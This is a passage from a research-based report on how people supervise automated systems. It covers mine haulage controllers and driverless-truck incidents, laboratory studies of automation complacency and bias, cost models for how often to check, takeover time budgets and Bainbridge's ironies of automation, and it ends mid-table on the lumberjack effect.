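Controllers also missed breaks. In control rooms on mine sites, Chirgwin often saw controllers go six hours without leaving the desk, even for the toilet, and sometimes the whole 12-hour shift. Frequently there was nobody to replace them. When a colleague did take over, that person had two workloads, and the controller usually came back early. Several controllers fell asleep at their desks. Breaks seemed to improve in the city-based centres, but many controllers there drove for more than 30 minutes after the shift.

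Chirgwin's evidence comes from observation, informal interviews and five months of working as a controller, which gave Chirgwin insight but could also bias the findings. Chirgwin did not measure how many hazards tired controllers missed. One loader operator in *Track 8* found the workload very similar to that of manual driving, while another found it higher because it was hard to concentrate after long periods of monitoring. Still, all seven control rooms had too few skilled controllers to provide adequate breaks. An employer that names a controller as a safeguard for 12 hours should be able to say who takes over during breaks, including a six-minute trip to the toilet.

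### Ratios reported in 2025 and 2026

Mining companies publish the size of their fleets more readily than the number of people supervising them. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) gives company figures for 78 driverless trucks at the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia, but no staffing ratio. If each controller supervised up to 25 trucks, the fleet would need four controllers at a time. Research with robots and drones provides more informative recent figures.

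*GURU* (2026) gives the highest ratio, describing American military field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The supervisor's measured workload repeatedly exceeded an overload threshold, so the studies are better evidence that this ratio is technically possible than that a person could sustain it through a shift.

Other projects divide supervision between people. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve robots that are learning tasks. One takes over robots remotely through a virtual-reality display, while the other stays on the floor, resets the robots and decides which ones need a takeover. Six robots per person is a modest ratio, but one of the two people can see the robots directly, which a remote haulage controller cannot do.

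*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates an operator's workload from trials of single robots. In a test-tube task, a robot needed 42 seconds of human intervention in 1,365 seconds of running. At that rate, ten robots would occupy an operator 30.8 percent of the time. For the easiest of the four tasks, the figure is 8.5 percent. *Reverse to Advance* warns that these averages do not show how many alerts could arrive at once or how long robots could wait for help, and nobody ran the ten robots together. The results therefore do not establish that one person could supervise 30 robots.

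*FleetScape* (2026), which presents a system for supervising drones, used fan-out to choose the fleet sizes for its study. Each drone needed the pilot about once every 263 seconds. A take-off after charging required only about 5 seconds of attention, but taking manual control required 38 and replanning a route 51. Take-offs made up about half of the interactions, so these times imply a fan-out between nine and twelve. This is a sensible way to make a first estimate, and a mine could do the same from its own logs, with separate estimates for dry and wet shifts.

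*Introducing ROADS* (2025), an experiment on remote operation of automated vehicles at road works, found that participants were more satisfied with two parallel requests than with one, though it stresses that they were alert and rested. It suggests that the real limit is how long a vehicle can go without attention and how many missed requests are acceptable. A truck that has stopped safely may be able to wait several minutes, but one that is about to meet a water cart can wait almost no time.

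### Fifty-three incidents

The formulas predict when an operator will be overloaded, but not whether an attentive operator could have prevented an accident. Some evidence on this comes from Western Australia, where Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 summaries of driverless-truck incidents from January 2010 to May 2021. Ten described a loss of traction on a wet road. In 18, a vehicle with a driver crossed the permission line of a driverless truck, making the truck brake, and seven of these incidents ended in a collision. The other 25 included a lightning strike, a technician who switched a truck to manual mode by mistake, and several cases of lost communication or unexpected movement.

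Once a truck begins to slide, a controller can do very little. One driverless truck lost traction near an excavator, on a road that a water truck had just sprayed, but stayed in its lane for about 45 metres. When it left the lane again, a stop command triggered heavy braking, and it slid another 20 metres. Another truck turned through about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side as it passed from wet ground to dry. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that emergency braking is always the best response to a skid, and a controller who pressed a stop button would have added more braking.

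The controller could probably have prevented some of the ten slides by slowing the fleet or closing the ramp earlier, if they had known about the water. The summaries rarely record whether anyone had reported the water to the control room.

Encroachments develop faster. A truck at 40 km/h covers 11 metres a second, so if a controller takes five seconds to notice a conflict and react, the truck travels 55 metres. By then the truck's own system will usually have started braking. In most of these cases the outcome depended on the truck's brakes and the other driver, and several of those drivers had been looking at the screen meant to protect them. One could not find the truck's permission line and was zooming out when its headlights turned towards him. Another misread the truck's position on the map and stopped three metres away from it. A third was concentrating on a screen mounted between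 the front seats, out of the line of sight to the road. A clearer display in the cab would have helped these drivers more than another controller in the control room.

The 53 summaries are useful for asking what information an operator would have needed, but they cannot show what share of accidents operators prevent. The regulator published them to draw attention to things that had gone wrong, and a controller who slows the trucks before a ramp becomes slippery creates no incident to summarise. The summaries also do not give the number of hours driven or interventions made.

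### The water cart and the excavator

The two best-documented collisions show that the opportunity to intervene can come well before the impact. In the water-cart collision of August 2014, the control-room operator had sent the autonomous haul truck into a turning loop that nobody had marked on the ground. The cart's driver tried too late to swerve and received minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged, according to WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*.

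The operator gave the instruction, so it would be odd to describe him or her as the last line of defence against it. Nothing suggests that the screen showed that the signs were missing, so more attention to it would probably not have helped. A radio call to the cart before the turn might have helped, but the operator would have needed a reason to think that its driver was unaware of the route. WorkSafe WA names inadequate management of changes to the roads in the control system as a contributory cause. The best time to prevent the collision was when somebody released the new loop for use, because a person could then have insisted that the crew mark the intersection and tell the drivers about it first.

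At Wilpinjong, on 27 May 2019, the operator had even less information. The excavator had no equipment to make it visible to the dozers' control system, and a second positioning system was not working because of a damaged sensor. As a result, the excavator's position was not available to the dozers or shown to the operator on a map. The overhead cameras had not been reset to cover the area, and their picture shared a screen with another system.

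After the midday break, the excavator driver discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee and the trainer in the control room, but they did not go over where each dozer was. He believed all three had moved to the southern end, but one was still working further north, in slot 16. He worked south behind a bank of loose material that hid the dozers from view. At about 1:40 pm he passed the end of the bank and entered slot 16 just as the dozer was reversing into it.

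The trainee had been watching a second dozer. When a third stopped pushing, the trainee switched to that one and began looking for the fault. This was reasonable, and it would count as an interaction in the fan-out formula. During that time, the dozer in slot 16 was visible at most as two small pictures in the side panel. It struck the excavator several times as it drove toward its programmed position, and stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, when the system detected that its tracks were slipping. The excavator driver tried to call the control room, but the radio channel was busy. By the time he got through on another channel, the dozer had stopped.

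An operator watching a single dozer with a clear rear view might have prevented the incident, but with three to supervise, one of them faulty, it would have taken luck. The conversation after the break was a much better opportunity, since anyone who named the three slots would have exposed the misunderstanding. The mine had also gone from one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015 to four in 2018, and its risk assessment had not considered whether the larger number called for more safeguards. The mine had identified automatic collision avoidance as an option but judged it not reasonably practicable.

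After the accident, the mine installed a system that automatically stops the dozers within 20 metres of the excavator. Anyone entering the area now carries a device that can stop all the dozers. The mine also gave the overhead cameras their own screen. The screen helps the operator supervise the dozers better, but the automatic stop would have prevented the collision even though the operator was busy with the third dozer.

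### Incident rates before and after automation

Even so, driverless trucks have been associated with fewer safety incidents. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that haul-truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia fell by more than 90 percent over four years spanning the introduction of driverless haulage. Rio Tinto has reported roughly a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its staffed ones. Some improvement is to be expected, because taking people out of the cab removes their lapses of attention and injuries to their backs and necks.

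However, the Jimblebar figure deserves little weight until someone reconciles the rates behind it. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) analysed 998 incidents and reports a fall of more than 90 percent between the site's first year (589 incidents per million hours) and its last (51). Over the whole period, driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours driven, about 11 percent fewer than the 968 for staffed trucks. Both averages are higher than the highest rate in any single year, 858, which is impossible if all the figures count the same incidents and hours.

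The safety record also depends on how people classify incidents. Pascoe and colleagues missed a significant portion of the driverless incidents until they widened their search from safety events to include events recorded as financial. If a slide with nobody in the cab counts as property damage, the safety record will improve even when the trucks slide just as often. The most common hazard also changed, from lack of driver awareness with staffed trucks to road conditions with driverless trucks.

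A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of driverless trucks from the effects of other changes made at the same time. A mine that introduces them may also widen its roads, restrict access and retrain its drivers, and any of these could reduce collisions by itself. Deaths are too rare for such a comparison to reveal much about them. Even a million truck-hours without a death would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three deaths per million hours.

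A falling incident rate does not show what the controller contributes. The rate could fall because controllers are vigilant, or because the trucks brake well even though the controllers are exhausted. To tell these explanations apart, a mine would have to compare shifts with different numbers of trucks per controller, on the same roads and in the same weather.

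## Why people stop checking reliable machines

A controller who stops watching a truck that hardly ever fails will see no consequence for weeks, and nobody will be able to tell from the incident rate. Psychologists have therefore mostly studied the problem in laboratories, where they can make a machine fail on a schedule and count the failures people miss. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated cockpits and other computer tasks, not from mines or factories.

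### How the checks thin out

Suppose a controller directs trucks and must also monitor the temperature of a conveyor bearing. An automatic cut-out stops the conveyor if the bearing overheats. In the first week, the controller checks the temperature every five minutes. Each check takes a few seconds, and the reading is always normal. Meanwhile, a truck is waiting or the telephone is ringing, and dealing with either brings a visible result. The controller starts checking less often, and because the cut-out works, nothing happens to reverse the habit. After a few months, an hour may pass between checks. If the cut-out then fails and the bearing burns out within ten minutes, the controller will probably not check the temperature until it is too late.

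Operators can stop checking a reliable machine without ever deciding to. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) explains this using the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed attitude that people form when they first encounter a device and that similar encounters reinforce. Routine, repetition and very high or very low workload encourage this attitude, and all of these can occur in a control room.

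An experiment in the same report shows how automation shifts attention. Twenty-four young adults performed three simulated flight tasks at once, and for part of the time the computer took over one of them. This helped them with the other tasks. When the computer steered, for example, they were better at spotting out-of-range gauges, although the benefit faded with practice. But they followed the automated task only loosely. Afterwards they reported half of the small deviations the researchers had built into the automated steering, and only a quarter of those in the automated fuel management. They may have noticed more than they remembered, because the researchers deliberately didn't ask after every block.

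Researchers know less about why people stop checking reliable machines than about when they stop. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* notes that researchers knew the circumstances well but had no strong psychological theory to explain the behavior, and offers a computer model to fill that gap.

People can also check less carefully without checking less often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this in people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, a habit known as "approval fatigue". Experienced programmers take short cuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it has passed its automated tests. The paper is a position paper that draws on other people's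 studies, and programming is very different from haulage. Still, a controller who approves every request to enter the autonomous zone could develop the same habit, and the log would show a prompt approval each time.

### Similar misses with different causes

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its real risk of failure requires, usually while busy with other tasks. The conveyor controller would be complacent if the bearing needed more checks than it got. People often confuse complacency with several other ways of missing a fault.

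*Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. A controller who agrees to reopen a ramp because the system recommends it, despite a radio report of standing water, commits an error of *commission*. A controller who has heard the same report but leaves the ramp open because no alarm has sounded commits an error of *omission*. In both cases the controller had the information, whereas a complacent operator may never have looked for it.

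Some of this bias may have little to do with machines. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors read chest X-rays with advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human colleague. Under either label, doctors who received inaccurate advice performed roughly 40 percent worse than those who received accurate advice. A controller might accept a wrong instruction from a supervisor as readily as one from a machine.

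The *vigilance decrement* is a decline in detection during a period of watching. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour of a two-hour session. The task involved no automation, and the participants had nothing else to do. Researchers have since observed the decline in industrial process control and semi-automated train operation.

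People also miss rare targets, even when they are actively searching. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that participants in a laboratory search task modelled on baggage screening missed about 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. An operator who inspects camera images of a conveyor for a torn belt has a similar task. The operator may look at every image and still answer "normal" too soon, because all the other images that week were normal.

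People can look straight at a problem without noticing it. Shin recounts a study in which radiologists searched a chest scan for lung nodules. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to the scan, and 83 percent of the radiologists failed to report it, although many had looked directly at it. An operator searching a dozer's display for a fault code may likewise overlook an excavator in the camera view.

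These differences affect what an employer can do. A shorter watch may help against the vigilance decrement, but it does not help a controller who has too many other tasks, and a clearer display does not help one who isn't looking at it.

### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) established complacency as a measurable effect in the experiments reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The 1992 report gives more detail on what appears to be the first of the two experiments, which had 24 participants aged 19 to 43.

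Each participant kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold their levels steady, and supervised four temperature and pressure gauges. The first two tasks were always manual, while a computer monitored the gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 gauge faults occurred at unpredictable times. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the displaced pointer and press the right key.

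For some participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the others, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Averaged over the participants, both arrangements left the person four or five faults to catch in each block. The researchers told everyone to focus on steering and fuel, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

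The two groups started at about the same level. From the second block onwards, the group with changing reliability caught significantly more of the faults the automation missed, and after the fourth block it caught over 80 percent. Detection in the group with constant reliability stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a catastrophic failure. The constant-reliability group then improved but did not catch up with the other group.

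All participants had detected faults well when they did the job manually, so differences in ability do not explain the result. The group with changing reliability was also no worse at steering or managing fuel, so it does not seem to have detected more faults by neglecting those tasks. The 1993 paper reports that when monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. They detected fewer failures only when they had other tasks to do at the same time.

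In the 1992 experiment, people whose automation consistently missed only two faults per block did not detect a significantly different share of faults from people whose automation consistently missed seven. The experiment found an effect of consistency but not of the level of reliability, which does not fit the usual summary that people check a machine less the more reliable it is. However, with only 24 people divided among four schedules, the researchers could easily have overlooked a real difference, and they tested no machine that was more than 87.5 percent reliable. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) repeats the stronger claim, which it calls the "automation conundrum", that operators become less vigilant and less able to intervene as automation becomes more reliable. That claim is plausible, but the 1992 results are weak evidence for it.

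The results also show how a worse machine with an alert person can catch more faults than a better machine with an inattentive one. Suppose a machine catches 87.5 percent of faults and a person catches 30 percent of those it misses. Together they catch about 91 percent. If the machine averages 72 percent but the person catches 80 percent of the rest, the total is about 94 percent. The 1992 report found that combined performance was better when the machine's reliability changed, especially after the total failure. Making a truck's brakes less reliable to keep the controller alert would still be a bad idea, because many faults develop too fast for a person to catch.

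### A single failure

Two to seven missed faults every ten minutes would be intolerable in an industrial machine. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions with a study in which the automation failed only once during a half-hour session. People who had other tasks were more likely to miss the failure than those who only had to monitor. People were also more likely to miss it late in the session than early on, which suggests that the vigilance decrement and complacency can add to each other.

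A design of this kind records one hit or one miss per person, so it can show what share of a group notices a first failure, but not how often a particular operator would notice the tenth. For most industrial safeguards the first failure matters more, because operators who miss it may not get a second chance.

### Experts, practice and instructions

Researchers largely treated complacency and automation bias as separate topics until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together the evidence on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. An operator who never opens the temperature display has failed to process available information, as has one who opens it but gives the reading no weight.

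Studies have found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also occurred in both groups and affected the decisions of teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions could prevent it. A mine therefore cannot assume that hiring experienced controllers, adding a warning to the induction course or asking a second person to confirm each decision will solve the problem. A second person who relies on the same recommendation may simply agree with it.

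The claim that complacency "cannot be prevented" applies only to the kinds of training that researchers had tried by 2010. Returning a task to the operator from time to time, however, reduces complacency in experiments, and employers can test whether such remedies work in a control room.

The 1992 experiment is a small example of the limits of instructions. Participants knew that the automation would miss faults, yet they still missed most of these faults when its reliability stayed constant. However, they had also been told to concentrate on the other two tasks. Many controllers are similarly told both to watch the trucks and to keep production moving.

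### Is it wrong to look so seldom?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not demonstrate complacency, an objection that affects most of this research. An operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously and should look less often at a machine that seldom fails, so even an operator who distributes attention perfectly will sometimes miss a failure. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and then show that he or she looked less often.

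The objection matters because "complacency" implies blame. According to the 1992 report, NASA's aviation incident database defined complacency as self-satisfaction based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. A count of missed faults cannot show whether that assumption was unjustified. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) studied people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions with the help of an imperfect aid. They acknowledge that checking the aid's advice as little as possible can be a sensible way to manage workload.

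A simple standard of optimal checking balances the cost of looking against the damage done while a fault goes unnoticed. Let c be the cost of one check, including the work it interrupts, λ the number of failures per hour, and h the damage per hour until someone notices. An operator who checks every T hours will on average notice a failure after T/2 hours. The total cost per hour is

c/T + λ·h·T/2

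and it is lowest when

T = √(2c/(λ·h))

If a check costs $2, an unnoticed fault does $400 of damage per hour and the machine fails once in 100 hours, the best interval between checks is one hour. If better maintenance reduces failures to one in 10,000 hours, the best interval becomes ten hours, so a machine that is a hundred times more reliable needs a tenth as many checks. The average failure then goes unnoticed for five hours instead of half an hour, even though the operator is checking as often as they should.

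Many faults must instead be caught before a deadline. Suppose that the conveyor bearing can be saved only in the first ten minutes after it starts to fail, and that losing it costs $60,000. Looking every ten minutes catches every failure and, at $2 a look, costs $12 an hour, which is worthwhile only if the bearing fails more often than once in 5,000 hours. If it fails less often, the cheapest policy is never to look. Looking at longer intervals is never the best choice, because each look costs the same and adds the same chance of catching a failure. By this standard, a sensible operator would stop checking altogether once the machine became reliable enough.

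If the failure could kill someone and the employer values preventing it at $10 million, checking every ten minutes is worth the cost even when the failure occurs only once in 800,000 hours. But operators would make nearly five million checks for each failure they found. They would probably not keep that up, which is a reason to install a second sensor instead of making the check part of their job.

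Moray and Inagaki are right that nobody can calculate how often the participants of the early 1990s should have looked, because the researchers did not specify how much a missed gauge fault or poor steering mattered. But two results suggest that participants whose automation had constant reliability looked too seldom. First, the other group caught far more faults with no measurable loss on the remaining tasks, so it seems people could have checked better with little harm to their other work. Second, by any reasonable standard, people should look more often when seven faults need catching than when two do, but the detection rates give no sign that they did. Both points rest on the absence of a measurable difference in a small experiment, so they are suggestive at most.

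The objection matters less to an employer than to a psychologist. Some failures will get through even if the controller checks exactly as often as is worthwhile, and in the bearing example all of them may. The controller deserves blame only for checking less than that, but either way the mine cannot count on a person to catch the failure.

### When the failure rate changes

The calculation also assumes that the operator knows λ. In practice, operators estimate it from experience, and those who have never seen a failure tend to put it close to zero. A machine may also become less reliable without warning. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan et al., 2026) describes how the operator then has to infer the decline from scattered and partly random errors while carrying on with the job.

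It is hard to notice that a system has become less reliable by checking a small sample of its decisions. Suppose that a system wrongly routes one truck in a hundred, and that after a software change it misroutes five in a hundred. A controller who checks 20 routes after the change has a 36 percent chance of finding no errors. Before the change, 20 checks had an 18 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding one error or none in 20 checks is therefore weak evidence of whether the system has deteriorated. With only a few checks per shift, the controller may take weeks to notice the fivefold increase. Counting errors across all shifts would reveal it sooner, provided someone is responsible for the count.

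### Interfering with a machine that is right

Work published or discussed in 2025 and 2026 has drawn attention to the opposite problem, in which people rely too little on a good machine. Parasuraman and Riley had already distinguished the two in 1997, calling overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They warned that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict how much anyone will rely on a machine.

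*Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people classified signals with and without a diagnostic aid. With the aid, they consistently did worse than an optimal strategy would have, and the gap was widest with the most reliable aid. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* found the same pattern with aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time. The two better aids improved people's performance and the worst did not. People gave every aid too little weight, which hardly affected their performance when the aid was close to guessing but lost them much of the benefit of a good one. Bartlett and McCarley's *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* also examined how far people fall short of a statistical ideal when they use an aid that is right 93 percent of the time.

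A person and an aid can even do worse together than the aid alone, as In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues about highly reliable AI. The test for an approval step shows when this happens. The figures below, for yes-or-no decisions, assume that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, that checking uses no resources, and that the person rejects 5 percent of the aid's correct answers.

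| The aid is right | Share of wrong answers the person must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 7.5% |
| 85% of the time | 28% |
| 96% of the time | 120%, which is impossible |

With the best aid, even a person who caught every error would make the overall result worse, because in 100 decisions they would correct four wrong answers and change nearly five right ones to wrong. However, a mine may well accept a few mistaken refusals if it loses $5,000 when a truck waits unnecessarily and far more when one slides off a ramp.

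*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Rieger and colleagues for both kinds of failure, in which overseers miss the AI's errors or introduce their own. The two failures arise in different kinds of task. In the signal experiments, people examine every case and have to give an answer, so they weigh the aid's output against their own opinion. In the gauge experiments, they are busy steering and often form no opinion at all. A controller can make both mistakes in one shift, missing a misrouted truck during a phone call and then overruling a correct route after the call.

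A company learns little by testing the machine and the operator separately. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports a research team's view that evaluations should test both together, including cases where the technology performs well, moderately and badly. The team said that good technology with a brief training course was not enough. A trial in which the system is always right would show how often people overrule it needlessly, but not whether they would notice a mistake.

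### From two hours at a computer to a twelve-hour shift

The participants in the 1993 experiments spent two hours at the simulation, split into half-hour sessions. They risked nothing by missing a gauge fault, and no colleagues called them while they worked. A control-room operator works twelve-hour shifts, often on the same system for years, and knows that a mistake could hurt someone. Some of these differences would make operators check less than the participants did, while others would make them check more.

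The largest difference between the experiments and work at a mine is probably how often faults occur. Participants had to catch between 12 and 42 faults an hour. If 25 trucks each ran for 5,000 hours between faults that only a person could catch, their controller would face one such fault every 200 hours, or about one in 17 shifts. The results on rare targets suggest that detection would be worse at that rate, but no experiment of a few hours can establish how much worse. On the other hand, serious consequences may make a controller more careful, an industrial fault often gives more than ten seconds' warning, and people in the pit can notice it too.

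The kind of work matters too. Vu and colleagues point out that research on people and automation mostly covers perception and movement tasks, often in emergencies, and ask how far its findings apply to office processes. Haulage control falls between the two, because the controller watches moving machines but also plans routes, fills in reports and answers calls. The experiments with competing tasks are therefore a better model of a busy control room than the single-task ones. Vu and colleagues also note that people who know a system will alert them properly to critical situations can concentrate on other work instead of watching every detail. That is reasonable if the alarms work, but in the gauge experiment the green light stayed on during the faults the person had to find.

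The direction of the effect can be generalized with some confidence. People with other work to do catch a smaller share of a machine's failures when it behaves consistently, and experience alone does not protect them. But a safety engineer would have no basis for using either group's percentage, whether the alternating group's 80 percent or the other group's low figure, as the detection rate for a haulage controller.

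A quiet night shift raises a different problem. When the trucks run smoothly and nobody calls, the controller has few competing tasks. The 1993 result for people who only monitored is less reassuring here than it might seem, because they had a fault to find every few minutes. A controller at four in the morning who has seen no fault for weeks is closer to Mackworth's watchers. None of these experiments reproduces the case of the controllers Chirgwin observed falling asleep at their desks.

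## Taking over when the automation fails

*Takeover* is the transfer of control from the machine to a person, from the first sign of trouble to an effective action. The operator has to notice the trouble, understand it, choose a response and carry it out, and then the machine or process takes time to respond. An operator who checks only rarely can take hours to notice, but even one who notices at once will be too late if the remaining steps take longer than the time available.

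### The time budget

A takeover succeeds only if

notice + understand + choose + act + machine response < time before harm

According to the incident summary that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote, the truck that slid for nine seconds on the overwatered ramp first braked moderately, slowing from 47 to 9 km/h while still in its lane. It then left its programmed path, which triggered critical braking, and slid for another four seconds. A person would therefore have had only about five seconds to keep it in its lane.

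Research on driving gives some idea of how long people need to take over. Saghafian and colleagues report that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take control. A truck at 47 km/h travels about 350 metres in that time. The figure may not hold for haulage, but a controller, unlike a driver, cannot look up and see the road.

Sitting in the cab does not guarantee a quick takeover either. In one of the Western Australian incidents, a driver who was calibrating a truck appears to have switched it to manual mode by accident. Fifteen seconds later, the truck mounted the bank of earth beside the road. A driver who thinks the computer is steering has no reason to use the controls, even when they are within reach, as they were here.

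A slow drift in a process plant gives the operator much more time. Suppose a reactor normally runs at 80°C and a partly blocked cooling line lets it warm by half a degree a minute. An alarm sounds at 95°C, and at 110°C the safety system shuts the reactor down and ruins the batch. The operator has 30 minutes from the alarm to act. The table compares this case with the slide. All the figures are invented except the five seconds, which come from the incident.

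| Step | Sliding truck | Warming reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 seconds | 1 minute |
| Understand | 5 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Choose | 2 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Act | 1 second | 5 minutes, for a colleague to open a valve by hand |
| Machine or process responds | 3 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Total | 14 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Time before harm | 5 seconds | 30 minutes |

The reactor operator succeeds with three minutes to spare. If the engineers had set the alarm at 100°C, the operator would have had only 20 minutes and finished seven minutes late. An operator who spotted the trend at 85°C would have had 50 minutes. The alarm setting therefore matters as much as the operator's speed. Average response times can also be misleading, because if understanding the fault takes 15 minutes instead of 10 on one night in five, the operator will lose the batch on those nights.

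In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) used a similar comparison to decide what to leave to people. She argued that operators can shut a process down manually if it can safely run on for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures in between, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until it needs little thought. This shortens the steps of understanding the failure and choosing a response, but it works only if the practised response suits the failure.

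### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge spends most of her paper explaining why operators who have supervised automation for years may need more time to take over and may do it less well.

Premise 1: Designers automate the tasks that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.

Premise 2: The remaining tasks include taking over in abnormal conditions, which demands more skill than normal running.

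Premise 3: A successful takeover requires manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves, and an up-to-date picture of its present state.

Premise 4: Skill and knowledge fade without use, and the picture takes time to build.

Premise 5: Automation removes the everyday control work through which operators used to maintain all three.

Conclusion: Automation leaves people with the hardest cases and takes away the practice and knowledge that those cases require.

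The first premise is itself ironic, because a designer may automate because operators seem unreliable and then depend on those same operators for everything that was too difficult to automate. The second premise follows because something is usually wrong with the process when an operator takes over, so the operator has to control it in an unusual way. Bainbridge concludes that such an operator should be more skilled than average and have less to do.

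Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites studies of process operators who had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced ones made the output swing above and below the target. An operator who has only watched the automation for years may have lost this manual skill. If the output starts to swing after a takeover, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too large. Correcting the swings also adds to the workload.

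Knowledge fades in a different way, because people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could replace this experience. She also worried that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had acquired under manual control, which later generations would not have.

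An operator's knowledge of the current state of the process goes out of date within a shift. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. The whole takeover of the warming reactor would last 32 minutes, so an operator who needed 15 minutes to understand its state would lose the batch.

Bainbridge also questions whether an operator can check a computer that makes decisions faster and from more data than any person could. The operator can judge whether a decision looks acceptable, but cannot verify in real time that the computer has followed its rules. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator should decide which of the computer's outputs to accept.

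The argument is persuasive about individual takeovers, but it does not show that automation makes a plant more dangerous overall. Suppose a manually controlled plant has 100 upsets a year and its operators mishandle 1 percent of them, causing one accident. Automation then handles 95 of the upsets. If the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 20 percent of the remaining five, the plant still has one accident a year. If they mishandle 10 percent, it has one every two years, even though each takeover is ten times as likely to fail as it was under manual control.

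The conclusion also matters less where a machine can stop. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when it is simple and cheap, and most driverless trucks can stop when something goes wrong. The fifth premise is weaker for operators who intervene often, and she accepts that frequent alarms give people experience of controlling and thinking about a process. Haulage controllers often practise reassigning trucks and answering the radio, but this does little to prepare them to handle a skidding truck.

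Her paper also includes some contrary evidence. She cites a study in which pilots using autopilot reported planning less deeply when the environment was abnormal, but more deeply when the emergency concerned the aircraft itself. The researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed the pilots to think. Automation that keeps working during a failure can therefore help a person deal with that failure.

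Her remedies also have limits. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator, but nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Written procedures cannot cover every event either, so companies train operators to follow instructions but then rely on their judgement when the instructions fall short. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators learn the least from daily work. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea of an irony, a solution that makes its problem worse, to the profession's standard remedies: training, procedures, design and automation itself.

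Operators may have their own reasons for practicing manual control. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connects this with the confidence and status that skill gives people. Running the process manually was against the rules, but the practice may have left those operators better prepared for a failure.

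### Slower decisions after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem, took over the task to varying degrees and then failed. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system worked.

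Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who has to choose a route compares the options and works out what each would mean, while a person who watches a computer choose may see the same information without doing that work. This lengthens the understanding and choosing steps in the time budget, even if the person notices the failure immediately.

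The participants had no other task, whereas people in the experiments on complacency missed faults mainly when they were busy. A mine could therefore relieve its controllers of every telephone call and manual report and still find them slow to decide after a failure. But the experiment measured navigation decisions, so it cannot show how many seconds a haulage controller would lose.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

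A higher degree of automation should improve routine performance, but if passive watching is the problem, it should also make operators perform worse after a failure. Researchers call this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall farther.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) tested this in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much was automated and by how well people did, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if more automation always goes with a higher score and −1 if it always goes with a lower one. They then averaged the tau values.

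| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
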